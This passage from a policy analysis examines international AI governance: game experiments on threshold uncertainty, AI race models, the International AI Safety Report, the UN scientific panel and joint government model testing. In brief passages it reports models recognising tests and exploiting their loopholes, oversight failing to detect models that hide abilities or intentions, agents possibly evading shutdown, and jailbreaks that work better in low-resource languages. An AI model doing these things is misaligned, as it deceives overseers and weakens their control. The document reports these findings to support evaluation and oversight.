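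The same reasoning gives the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation should fail. Let *X* be the loss, *c* the price of an expensive chip, *b* the payment each member gets per chip, and *R* the width of the range in which the threshold may lie. Buying the chip is worthwhile for an individual if *X*/*R* + *b* is at least *c*, so the range can be no wider than

*R* = *X* / (*c* − *b*) = 15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips.

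*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction by adding three narrower ranges to two of the earlier versions. Each version again had ten groups of ten.

| Where the threshold could lie | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
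| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 154 |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 117 |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 113 |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 77 |

The six other groups in the 145–155 version still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the 140–160 version, no group escaped, although the range was only ten chips wider.

### What research would have to narrow

The results suggest that learning how bad a disaster would be helps cooperation less than learning where the threshold for it lies. For AI, the threshold might be the level of ability at which a model could give a novice real help with a pathogen, or at which an agent could evade attempts to shut it down. Evaluations and threat models can narrow the range in which the threshold might lie. They may have to narrow it a great deal, because when the range shrank from 100 chips to 20, groups bought more chips but none avoided disaster. The extra chips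 would have helped more if the harm had grown gradually.

Research could also make safeguards cheaper, which could make cooperation possible while scientists still disagreed about the threshold. Under the formula, if the expensive chips cost 50 cents instead of €1, the widest range compatible with cooperation would rise from about 16 chips to 33. Agreement would still not be automatic, because buying nothing remains a stable outcome if everyone expects the others to buy nothing.

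In practice, better evidence arrives after states have already begun to act, or failed to. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reproduced this situation with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If a group's contributions fell short of a threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of these other groups unexpectedly received a narrower range.

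At a threshold of $120, 90% of the groups that knew the figure would have avoided disaster, compared with 30% of those that stayed uncertain. A warning that the threshold was between $84 and $156 raised the share only to 40%, while a narrower warning, of between $108 and $132, raised it to 70%. With ten groups in each version, the increase from 30% to 70% could be due to chance, but the narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the later rounds. Precise evidence can apparently still help even when it arrives late.

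### From students to states

Barrett and Dannenberg's instructions to the students never mentioned the climate, so the results do not depend on the students' beliefs about global warming and could in principle apply to any threshold that a group can avoid crossing by acting together. That makes it more reasonable to apply the results to AI, but the game was far simpler than the situation governments face.

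The students knew that a threshold existed, and in the versions where its position was uncertain, they knew the odds of each possible position. Nobody knows the odds for AI, and some experts doubt that there is a threshold. It is unclear how much worse this makes the problem. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, groups did worse in some experiments when they didn't know the odds, while other experiments showed no significant effect.

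The players were also equals whose contributions were added together. In AI, companies in two countries build almost all the leading models, and one reckless developer might cause a disaster whatever the others spend on safety. Having so few players should make agreement easier, but it also lets any one of them wreck it. Unlike the students, states can talk for years rather than minutes and can punish one another for breaking promises.

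The biggest difference is that no student could win anything by reaching the threshold first. A state might gain military and economic power by being the first to build a more advanced AI system, and models of technology races include this incentive.

### Knowing how close a rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which information about rivals can make a disaster more likely. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

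A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than skimping on safety. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose.

If two teams with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1 each know only their own capability, each does best to choose a safety level of half that capability. With capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, the stronger team chooses 0.75 and the weaker one 0.6. The stronger team wins, with a 25% chance of disaster.

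If both teams know both numbers, the weaker team can see that it is close. It considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster, so it is willing to abandon every precaution to reach a score of 1.2. The stronger team can stay ahead only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, the size of its lead, which raises the chance of disaster to 70%.

The same knowledge would have helped if the teams had been far apart in capability. With capabilities of 1.9 and 0.8, the stronger team could be completely safe and still win, and it would choose to be safe if it knew this. Otherwise it would choose a safety level of 0.95 and run a 5% risk. The middle column below gives averages over all possible pairs of teams. The last column is for a race with less enmity, in which skill counts for less.

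| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster, *μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing everyone's capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own in the first race, but less dangerous in the second. Both races are safest when teams don't know even their own capabilities, because a team then can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or spoil a victory it would have had anyway. Governments can hardly aim for that, since states and companies know at least roughly what they can do. A more practical finding is that lower enmity always reduces the danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust through joint projects and shared discoveries, and note that secrecy about capabilities can get in the way.

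### When luck helps decide the race

The higher score always wins in that model, which is unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

e^(*m·k*₁) / (e^(*m·k*₁) + e^(*m·k*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.3, a state wins 57% of the time if *m* is 1 and 95% of the time if *m* is 10.

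The advice about openness depends on how decisive a lead in capability is, which the model represents as *m*. In the main simulation, which has high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. At that point, a lead of 0.3 wins about 86% of the time. When *m* is lower, competitors gain little by cutting corners even if they are close, and weak competitors can still see from public information that they have no realistic chance.

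The Cold War provides examples of both effects. In the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted about the number of Soviet long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans responded by building faster. By 1961 they had 40 such missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four, but they went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Reliable information might have slowed them down. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had the opposite effect. It proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in a close contest, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases are weak evidence that it is correct.

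For AI, the practical question is how decisive a small lead would be. The authors expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures and progress becomes more predictable. In 2023, when they wrote this, they thought fears of imminent, transformative AI were mostly hype. Since then, the length of tasks AI can complete has grown steadily, which looks like the predictable progress they associate with a decisive race. If so, publishing exactly how close two rivals are has become riskier.

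Free riding also arises in an extension of the model. In the basic form only the winner's precautions matter, but in the extension the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, so each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution. When nobody knows any capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and the states are equally responsible for safety, each state's effort can fall to 55% of what it would otherwise be. Safety in such a race is close to a total-effort good, and the states underfund it for the same reason as in the two-state example.

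### When states spend safety progress on risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how sharing a safeguard can backfire, even though it seems harmless compared with sharing a capability score. In its model, two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. A state that learns enough can eventually deploy the technology without risk.

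In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low, one state is ahead, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state uses it. If the powerful version carries a 22% risk, both states wait, and if the one behind catches up, both use the weaker version. If a new safeguard cuts the risk of the powerful version to 16%, both states deploy it at once. With the example's other values, the chance that the race ends in disaster then rises from about 4% to about 17%, because the states take a risk they had previously avoided.

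The result depends on the states holding back to begin with. If they are already deploying the most powerful version at every stage, they have no further risks to take, and any improvement in safety is a gain. States are more likely to be in this position when enmity is high. A large enough improvement can also outweigh the extra risks it encourages. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share a partial advance until it reduces the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. They do not conclude that safety research is generally harmful.

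*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that a moderately hostile or weak competitor that has fallen behind tends to wait until it has caught up before gambling on an unsafe system. A very hostile competitor that is behind but still capable may gamble before catching up, and in that case the danger falls if it does catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency among people who chose between safe and unsafe development in a game of at least five rounds. However, helping a rival catch up is an awkward policy, and it may turn one that was too far behind to compete into a capable and reckless competitor. Stafford and colleagues think reducing hostility may work better.

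### What this means for sharing

All three race models assume that the competitors know how dangerous each choice is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, for example, a team knows exactly how much risk it adds by cutting its precautions. Real governments don't know this, and much of joint preparation is meant to help them find out. A state that learns that a type of system is more dangerous than it thought has a selfish reason to slow down, whatever its rival does. The models therefore give states little reason to withhold evidence about the danger itself.

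*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) supports a similar distinction. In its model of two states, certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages racing, while moderate doubt makes a joint pause rational in more cases. The states' doubt is about whether superintelligence can be built, whereas the students in the threshold experiments, where uncertainty destroyed cooperation, were unsure where the disaster lay. Conditions would be best for cooperation if states clearly understood the danger but had some doubt that superintelligence was possible.

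Research into a model's dangers often reveals its capabilities too. If an evaluation finds that a model can break into well-defended networks, other governments learn of the danger, but they also learn that such a model is possible and who has it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) is about this problem. Institutes can reduce it by sharing test methods freely and reporting whether a model exceeded an agreed limit instead of its detailed scores. They can also choose research topics that reveal little about how to build a more powerful system.

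Such precautions matter more for the leading companies' unreleased systems than for models already on sale, which rivals can test for themselves. If those unreleased systems are as far ahead as insiders say, competitors may be underestimating how far behind they are. Disclosure could persuade a distant competitor to stop racing or provoke one close enough to catch up, and outsiders cannot easily tell which would happen.

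A leading state can also trade knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the state that is behind gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. The bargain can hold without an outside enforcer, but when the prize for winning is large, it works only for some sizes of gap between the two states.

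## Shared scientific assessments

Scientific assessments survey existing research for governments. Many governments lack the experts to write their own survey and would not trust one written by a rival. Two assessments of AI now serve many states at once: the International AI Safety Report, which began at the Bletchley summit, and that of the United Nations' scientific panel.

An assessment starts with a mandate from governments. Somebody then chooses the authors, who decide which evidence to rely on. Outsiders comment on the drafts, and governments may or may not use the published report. People usually measure assessment bodies against the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments have far more control over the work.

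| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate from | Governments at Bletchley, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Two UN agencies, 1988 |
| Authors | More than 30 writers under one chair | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly | Hundreds of scientists, mostly government nominees |
| Role of governments in the text | Their nominees comment, but the writers decide | None required | They approve the summary line by line |
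| Time per report | About a year | A year | Six to seven years |

### How the Safety Report is made

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the International AI Safety Report and has final responsibility for it. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026, shortly before the AI summit in New Delhi. The writers summarise other people's research and have full discretion over what to include.

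States take part through an advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues list nominees from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the United Nations. China is on the list and the United States is not, although many of the writers work at American universities. Specialists read early drafts of the sections they know about. The panel, senior researchers, charities and companies then read the combined draft, and the writers adopt the comments they find convincing. No government can remove a finding, but none has agreed to the findings either, and any government can later say that it did not.

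Companies whose products the report assesses, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, comment on the draft. It would be hard to do without them, because they know things about their models that nobody else does. They probably influence the report more through what they choose to publish than through their comments. The report relies mostly on published evidence, so a company can keep a worrying test result out of it by not publishing that result.

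The report also depends heavily on Britain. Nine of the 14 people in its secretariat work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and the British state owns the copyright. The series could suffer badly if the British government lost interest.

### What the 2026 edition found

On biological weapons, the 2026 edition covers both chatbots and the specialised AI tools that scientists use, for example to design proteins. Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the high-performing specialised tools could be misused. The safeguards that companies added to their chatbots in 2025 do not apply to these tools. The companies added these safeguards because tests had not shown the chatbots to be safe. This does not prove that the chatbots were dangerous, because the tests may have been poor.

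Evidence on AI and cyberattacks comes from hacking competitions, where AI agents have placed in the top 5%, and from AI companies' own security analyses of real attacks. Competition problems are tidier than real networks, and a company can only see attackers who use its service, so these analyses miss anyone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer.

The finding that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control rested partly on their trouble with long tasks. At the end of 2025, agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, compared with tasks that take under ten minutes a year earlier.

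The finding that models lacked certain dangerous abilities is less reassuring if the tests were poor. Bengio and colleagues warn that models recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. This makes the finding less certain, but it is still useful because it specifies which abilities were missing, so later researchers can check whether they have appeared.

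### How the UN chose its panel

The General Assembly created the UN panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The panel has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. It must report to governments once a year and may add shorter briefs, such as the one it issued in September 2026.

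UN Secretary-General António Guterres put out an open call for candidates. There were more than 2,600, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole in February 2026. The co-chairs are Bengio, for Canada, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The United States and China each have two members.

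The result was 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote. The vote was on who should sit on the panel, though people often describe it as a vote on whether to have one. The Assembly had adopted the resolution creating the panel six months earlier without a vote. The United States could have forced a vote then. At the same meeting, it demanded one on an unrelated text about the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to oppose that text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

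### What Washington, Beijing and the developing countries want

In February, the US representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should keep to its core missions "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* quotes the US mission as saying, "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate."

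This objection is wrong about the panel, whose members can only summarise research and whose reports no state has to act on. It makes more sense when applied to the Global Dialogue. In Resolution 79/325, the General Assembly asks the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for governing AI. Such understandings sometimes become rules, so a government that wants no international rules has some reason to object early.

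American scientists serve on the panel despite the United States' opposition to it, and officials in Washington can still read its reports. The opposition does its harm when a finding calls for action. American companies have most of the world's AI computing power, so the US government is best placed to act on a finding about a dangerous model, but it has also said more clearly than any other government that the panel is the wrong body to produce such findings.

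China voted for the panel. Its representative wanted "capacity-building" to be a core issue in the panel's work, meaning help for poorer countries to obtain and use AI and learn to govern it. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that speaks jointly with China on such matters, regretted that there had been a vote. Iran's representative said that developing countries must be heard. *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, calls the panel a "high-level collaboration mechanism", a warmer description than any American official has given it.

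These countries had a grievance before the panel existed. The UN's trade and development agency has counted 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. But their priorities could draw the panel away from catastrophic risk. Its forty members work part-time, so the more they write about access to computing power, the less they can write about pathogens.

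Including more countries is fairer, and it can also produce better evidence about catastrophic risks. The United Nations panel points out that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Someone seeking help with a weapon could exploit this weakness from anywhere, and researchers who speak those languages are the most likely to notice it.

### The preliminary report

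The panel's members first met in March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report represents a "broad consensus", but no member necessarily endorses every point. The panel describes it as a baseline for wider consultation with outside experts. The first full report will follow in 2027.

Its most striking material on catastrophe concerns cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model called Mythos because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Among the results the panel describes, a model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being unusually secure, that let an outsider crash a machine with two malformed packets. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in code that automated tools had run five million times without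 detecting the flaw. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

The panel also cites CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known flaws in real programs. The best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. All this work can help defenders, and the Firefox figures show that it already has. But an attacker needs only one flaw that defenders have not yet fixed. The panel sees poorer countries as more exposed because they rely on foreign software and have fewer people to protect it.

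On loss of control, the panel emphasises weak oversight. It finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that existing oversight cannot dependably detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions. This is compatible with the Safety Report's finding that systems could not yet escape control, because oversight can be weak even when systems are not capable enough to escape it. The panel adds that AI is speeding up its own development. In one set of research engineering tasks, agents beat human researchers on work of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks.

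The panel is far less certain about biological risks. It finds that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to make and use engineered pathogens, but lists the size of the danger among the questions scientists cannot yet answer with confidence. The Safety Report reaches much the same conclusion.

The agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it seems. Bengio chairs both bodies, and two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN panel also cites that report repeatedly, including when it describes the evidence dilemma. If the Safety Report contains a misreading of a body of research, the UN panel could easily have repeated it.

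### What the panel may not study

Resolution 79/325 limits the panel to "the non-military domain". The members have taken this to exclude all military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons. They also leave out the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military. The limit was probably one of the concessions needed to adopt the resolution without a vote, since few states want a UN body looking into their weapons programmes.

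The panel may examine whether a model would help a terrorist group make a virus, but not whether it would help a state's weapons laboratory, or make a state's programme cheaper or easier to hide. This excludes some of the most capable actors, since states have had much more success with biological weapons than terrorist groups have. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 and caused no known infections. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and an accidental anthrax leak from one of its plants in 1979 killed at least 66.

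The military exclusion limits what the panel can report about users more than what it can report about abilities. A model that can break into an electricity company's systems can do so for a criminal or an army, and the panel is free to report that the ability exists. It cannot report how armies plan to use that ability, whether a military AI system might mistake an exercise for an attack, or how rivalry between armed forces pushes states to deploy systems before they understand them. It also cannot examine loss of control in military settings, where a misbehaving system would have access to the most powerful tools. The Safety Report has no such exclusion, but it has no chapter on war either, so catastrophic risks from military AI are left mainly to direct talks between governments, whose evidence is mostly secret.

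The resolution also limits the panel's advice by asking for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a formula familiar from the IPCC. The panel may report that a safeguard blocks most attempts to get AI help with a pathogen, and what the safeguard costs, but it may not tell governments to require it. The Safety Report makes no policy recommendations either, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

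The restriction makes sense because governments that disagree about policy can accept a shared description of the facts more easily than shared instructions. But it leaves someone else to decide how much danger is acceptable. In June 2026 the EU asked the co-chairs how they would communicate an obvious need for action without overstepping their mandate (European Union, *EU Statement*, 2026). The preliminary report gives a partial answer, since in places it comes close to recommending action. It calls AI agents a change that "demands action" and says that human oversight should become measurable. Guterres, who is not bound by the restriction, urged leaders at the launch to act together "without delay", the United Nations reported.

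The panel also has to rely on existing research, and it has no power to test a model or demand a company's records. Even government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel can know little about companies' unreleased systems beyond what the companies publish.

### Approval line by line

The IPCC involves governments much more closely. They help decide which questions the scientists will address and comment on the drafts. At the end, delegates from up to 195 countries meet the scientists and go through the summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the full report, so governments bargain over wording and emphasis more than over the science.

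Governments can remove material from the summaries of IPCC reports before approving them. In 2014, they cut figures that grouped countries by income from a summary on reducing emissions, because some feared the grouping's implications for the climate negotiations. The information remained in the full report, which far fewer people read. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) regard this approval procedure as the IPCC's most serious independence problem.

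Governments find it harder to disown a text that their own delegates have approved, and negotiators can start from an agreed account of the danger. Approval does not always prevent governments from distancing themselves from a text later. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, but that December the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait blocked a climate conference from "welcoming" the report. However, they had to object publicly, and other delegates could point out that the four had already accepted its summary.

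Slow assessments would be a serious problem for AI. According to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an assessment takes six to seven years at the IPCC and about three at its counterpart for biodiversity. If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four to seven months, it would grow 35 to 500 times in three years and more than a thousand times in six. The trend may not last, but even if it slowed by half, a report that took as long as the IPCC's would describe systems that nobody used any more.

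Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries when the UN set up the AI panel, says that governments argued over this trade-off. The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have more say in choosing experts. The richer Northern countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed working rules, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own procedures. At the IPCC, a meeting of all the member states decides the procedures.

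A workable compromise may be for the panel to publish its full report as soon as the scientists finish, and for governments to negotiate a few pages of main findings afterwards, with no deadline. Delays in the negotiations would then not hold up the evidence. The risk is that the negotiated summary would be milder than the full report and that ministers would quote it instead.

### One assessment or two

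Before the UN panel existed, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued for two separate assessments in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They thought no single body could be quick, technically deep, broad and politically legitimate at once. They wanted the UN to produce broad reports over several years, which they saw as its strength, with member states closely involved, much as the IPCC does. A separate, smaller body led by independent scientists would report every year on the risks of advanced AI alone. They warned that putting both under one organisation could make the narrower report slower, less focused and less independent.

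The Safety Report has concentrated on advanced AI since it narrowed its scope in 2026, while the UN panel covers a wide range of subjects, including schools, farming, jobs, children's rights and minority languages.

The General Assembly gave its AI panel a yearly deadline and kept governments out of the drafting, so the UN has built a second quick, scientist-led body with a wider remit. The panel's 40 members, scattered around the world, produced their first report in only three months. But the UN's advantage was supposed to be that its member states would own the result, and they don't. Nobody is now producing the slow, negotiated assessment that Pouget and colleagues had in mind.

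The worry about political interference looks justified. The Safety Report appeared days before the United States voted against the UN panel, and the dispute did not delay it. If a single UN body had been responsible for all the work, the work would have depended on the outcome of that dispute. The Safety Report has not escaped politics altogether, since the American government is missing from its list of nominees as well. But two bodies with different sponsors are harder to shut down than one. That may be the best argument for having both, though it would be stronger if they shared fewer people.

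### Conflicts of interest

The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and to keep doing so if appointed. It does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Members have also promised, as UN experts, not to take instructions from any government or other source.

Doubts about these arrangements began when the members were appointed. Ukraine abstained in February because of the Russian nominee, who the Ukrainian delegate said had close links with Russian institutions and helped manage a large state-owned bank. In June the EU asked how the panel handled conflicts of interest in practice, given members' ties to technology companies and national research institutes. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

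Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden found few answers in the preliminary report. It names the donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money came originally from the technology industry. It does not give the amounts or any conditions attached to the money, and it contains no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture, and Dignum herself served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

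On 25 September, the British news site Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026). The investigation reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose systems it assesses. It also reported that the UN acknowledged there were conflicts.

The acknowledgement matters because the panel's authority rests on its independence, but it does not show that anyone changed a finding to please a donor. The direction of any such bias is also unclear. An investor in an AI company might want its risks played down, but some of these investors have also funded research into those risks. Jaan Tallinn, for example, led Anthropic's first large funding round and has been one of the main donors to work on existential risk. Readers could therefore cite the donors as grounds for suspecting the panel of either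 understating or exaggerating the danger.

Tucker and colleagues raise a version of the second suspicion. They find it unclear why the report puts so much weight on advanced AI and catastrophe, and observe that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. The report's contents only partly support them. Catastrophic risk is prominent in the summary, but only one of the seven chapters of findings is about security, and that chapter also covers energy, water and electronic waste. Their request that the panel explain how it ranks its subjects is reasonable whether or not the report overemphasizes catastrophe.

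They have a stronger case about evidence. The panel warns that developers assess their own products, yet it relies on developers' figures for much of what it reports about capabilities. Its passage on Mythos draws heavily on Anthropic's accounts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had already reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them, the ability the panel chose to illustrate. The preliminary report does not mention that outsiders were less sure.

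Excluding everyone with ties to industry would avoid conflicts of interest, but a panel without them would know much less about the systems it assesses, because private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Other scientific bodies manage conflicts of interest rather than trying to eliminate them. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

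Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish individual declarations and set up a committee with rules for when a member must step aside. They want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money can be traced to a particular piece of work. They also want the panel to be more firmly separated from the UN office that runs the secretariat. That office has its own policies to promote, and Oweke writes that governments had been unwilling to put it in charge of supporting the panel. The people who help edit and draft the reports answer to the panel on content.

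These measures would not take long to introduce. The panel has reason to act quickly because Resolution 79/325 allows the General Assembly to reconsider the panel's future during the session that opens in September 2027, the year of the panel's first full report.

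## Joint testing of AI models by government institutes

Government institutes can test AI models themselves, whereas an assessment panel can only report existing measurements. Some institutes have run joint tests since 2024. They have learned a good deal about measurement, but they have mostly used models that anyone can download and tested for ordinary risks.

### The Network

Government institutes do most of their joint testing of AI models through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore,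 the United Kingdom and the United States.

China and India are not members of the Network. China's absence matters more, because its companies build the strongest models outside the United States. The Network can test Chinese models that anyone can download, but it cannot expect access to those that Chinese companies keep private. The Chinese government also has little reason to accept results from tests it did not help design. Any exchange on testing between the US and Chinese governments has to go through their direct talks. India hosted the 2026 summit, but Singapore's institute carried out the Network's tests of models in Hindi.

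CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the governments changed the Network's mandate and name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. Britain became the Network's coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The new name leaves out "safety", which Britain and the United States had already removed from their own institutes' names that year. The Network's first guide for testers, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), begins with the need to build trust and support "confident adoption" of AI.

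Governments probably find it easier to agree on measurement than on safety. The US government voted against the UN panel but has stayed in the Network. However, a body devoted to measurement could do useful work for years without testing for any catastrophic risk.

The members completed their guide in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. They plan more guidance, especially on agents. The third joint exercise dates from July 2025, and UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting does not mention a fourth.

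### The three exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Four main models, unnamed |
| Tasks | School maths, reading, general knowledge | Refusing harmful requests; hacking puzzles | Fraud and data leaks; hacking puzzles |
| Languages | 14, in one of the tests | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
| Who took part | US, UK and Singapore ran the tests | Nine members, with US input on hacking | The same nine, without the US |

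In the first exercise, a trial run, testers from three countries gave the same model the same school maths problems and got different scores. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives Singapore's first result as 89.9% correct, compared with 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. The testers shared their code and read one another's transcripts. They traced the gap to how a program extracted the final answer from the model's text and to the limit on how much the model could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

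Testers from three governments gave a model the same reading test and got different scores, though none of them made a mistake. Some questions had no answer in the text, to check whether the model would invent one. British testers used basic instructions and got a score of 73.3 out of 100. Singaporean testers added four worked examples and got 77.5. American testers told the model to reason step by step, spent longer refining their instructions, and got 82.7. If the three governments had agreed to act on a score of 80 or higher, only the United States would have acted.

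To deal with this problem, the NAAIMES guide now recommends that testers always score answers in the same way, but lets them use different prompts if they want to find out the most a model can do. For a dangerous ability, governments should care most about the highest score any competent tester can get, because an attacker will also look for the prompt that works best.

The second exercise tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. The institutes translated about 700 prompts into languages including Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, copyright, violent and non-violent crime, and "jailbreaks", which are tricks to make a model ignore its rules. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.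 Results were mostly slightly worse in other languages than in English. Defences against jailbreaks were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time.

Another AI model also graded the responses, and its grades differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. It often accepted responses that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. One prompt was a question about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The tested model answered that the hair needed its root and proper storage, and suggested seeing a lawyer. The AI grader accepted this response, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the test.

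Reviewers also had to allow for local law. One prompt used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to test respect for copyright, but Canadian reviewers pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

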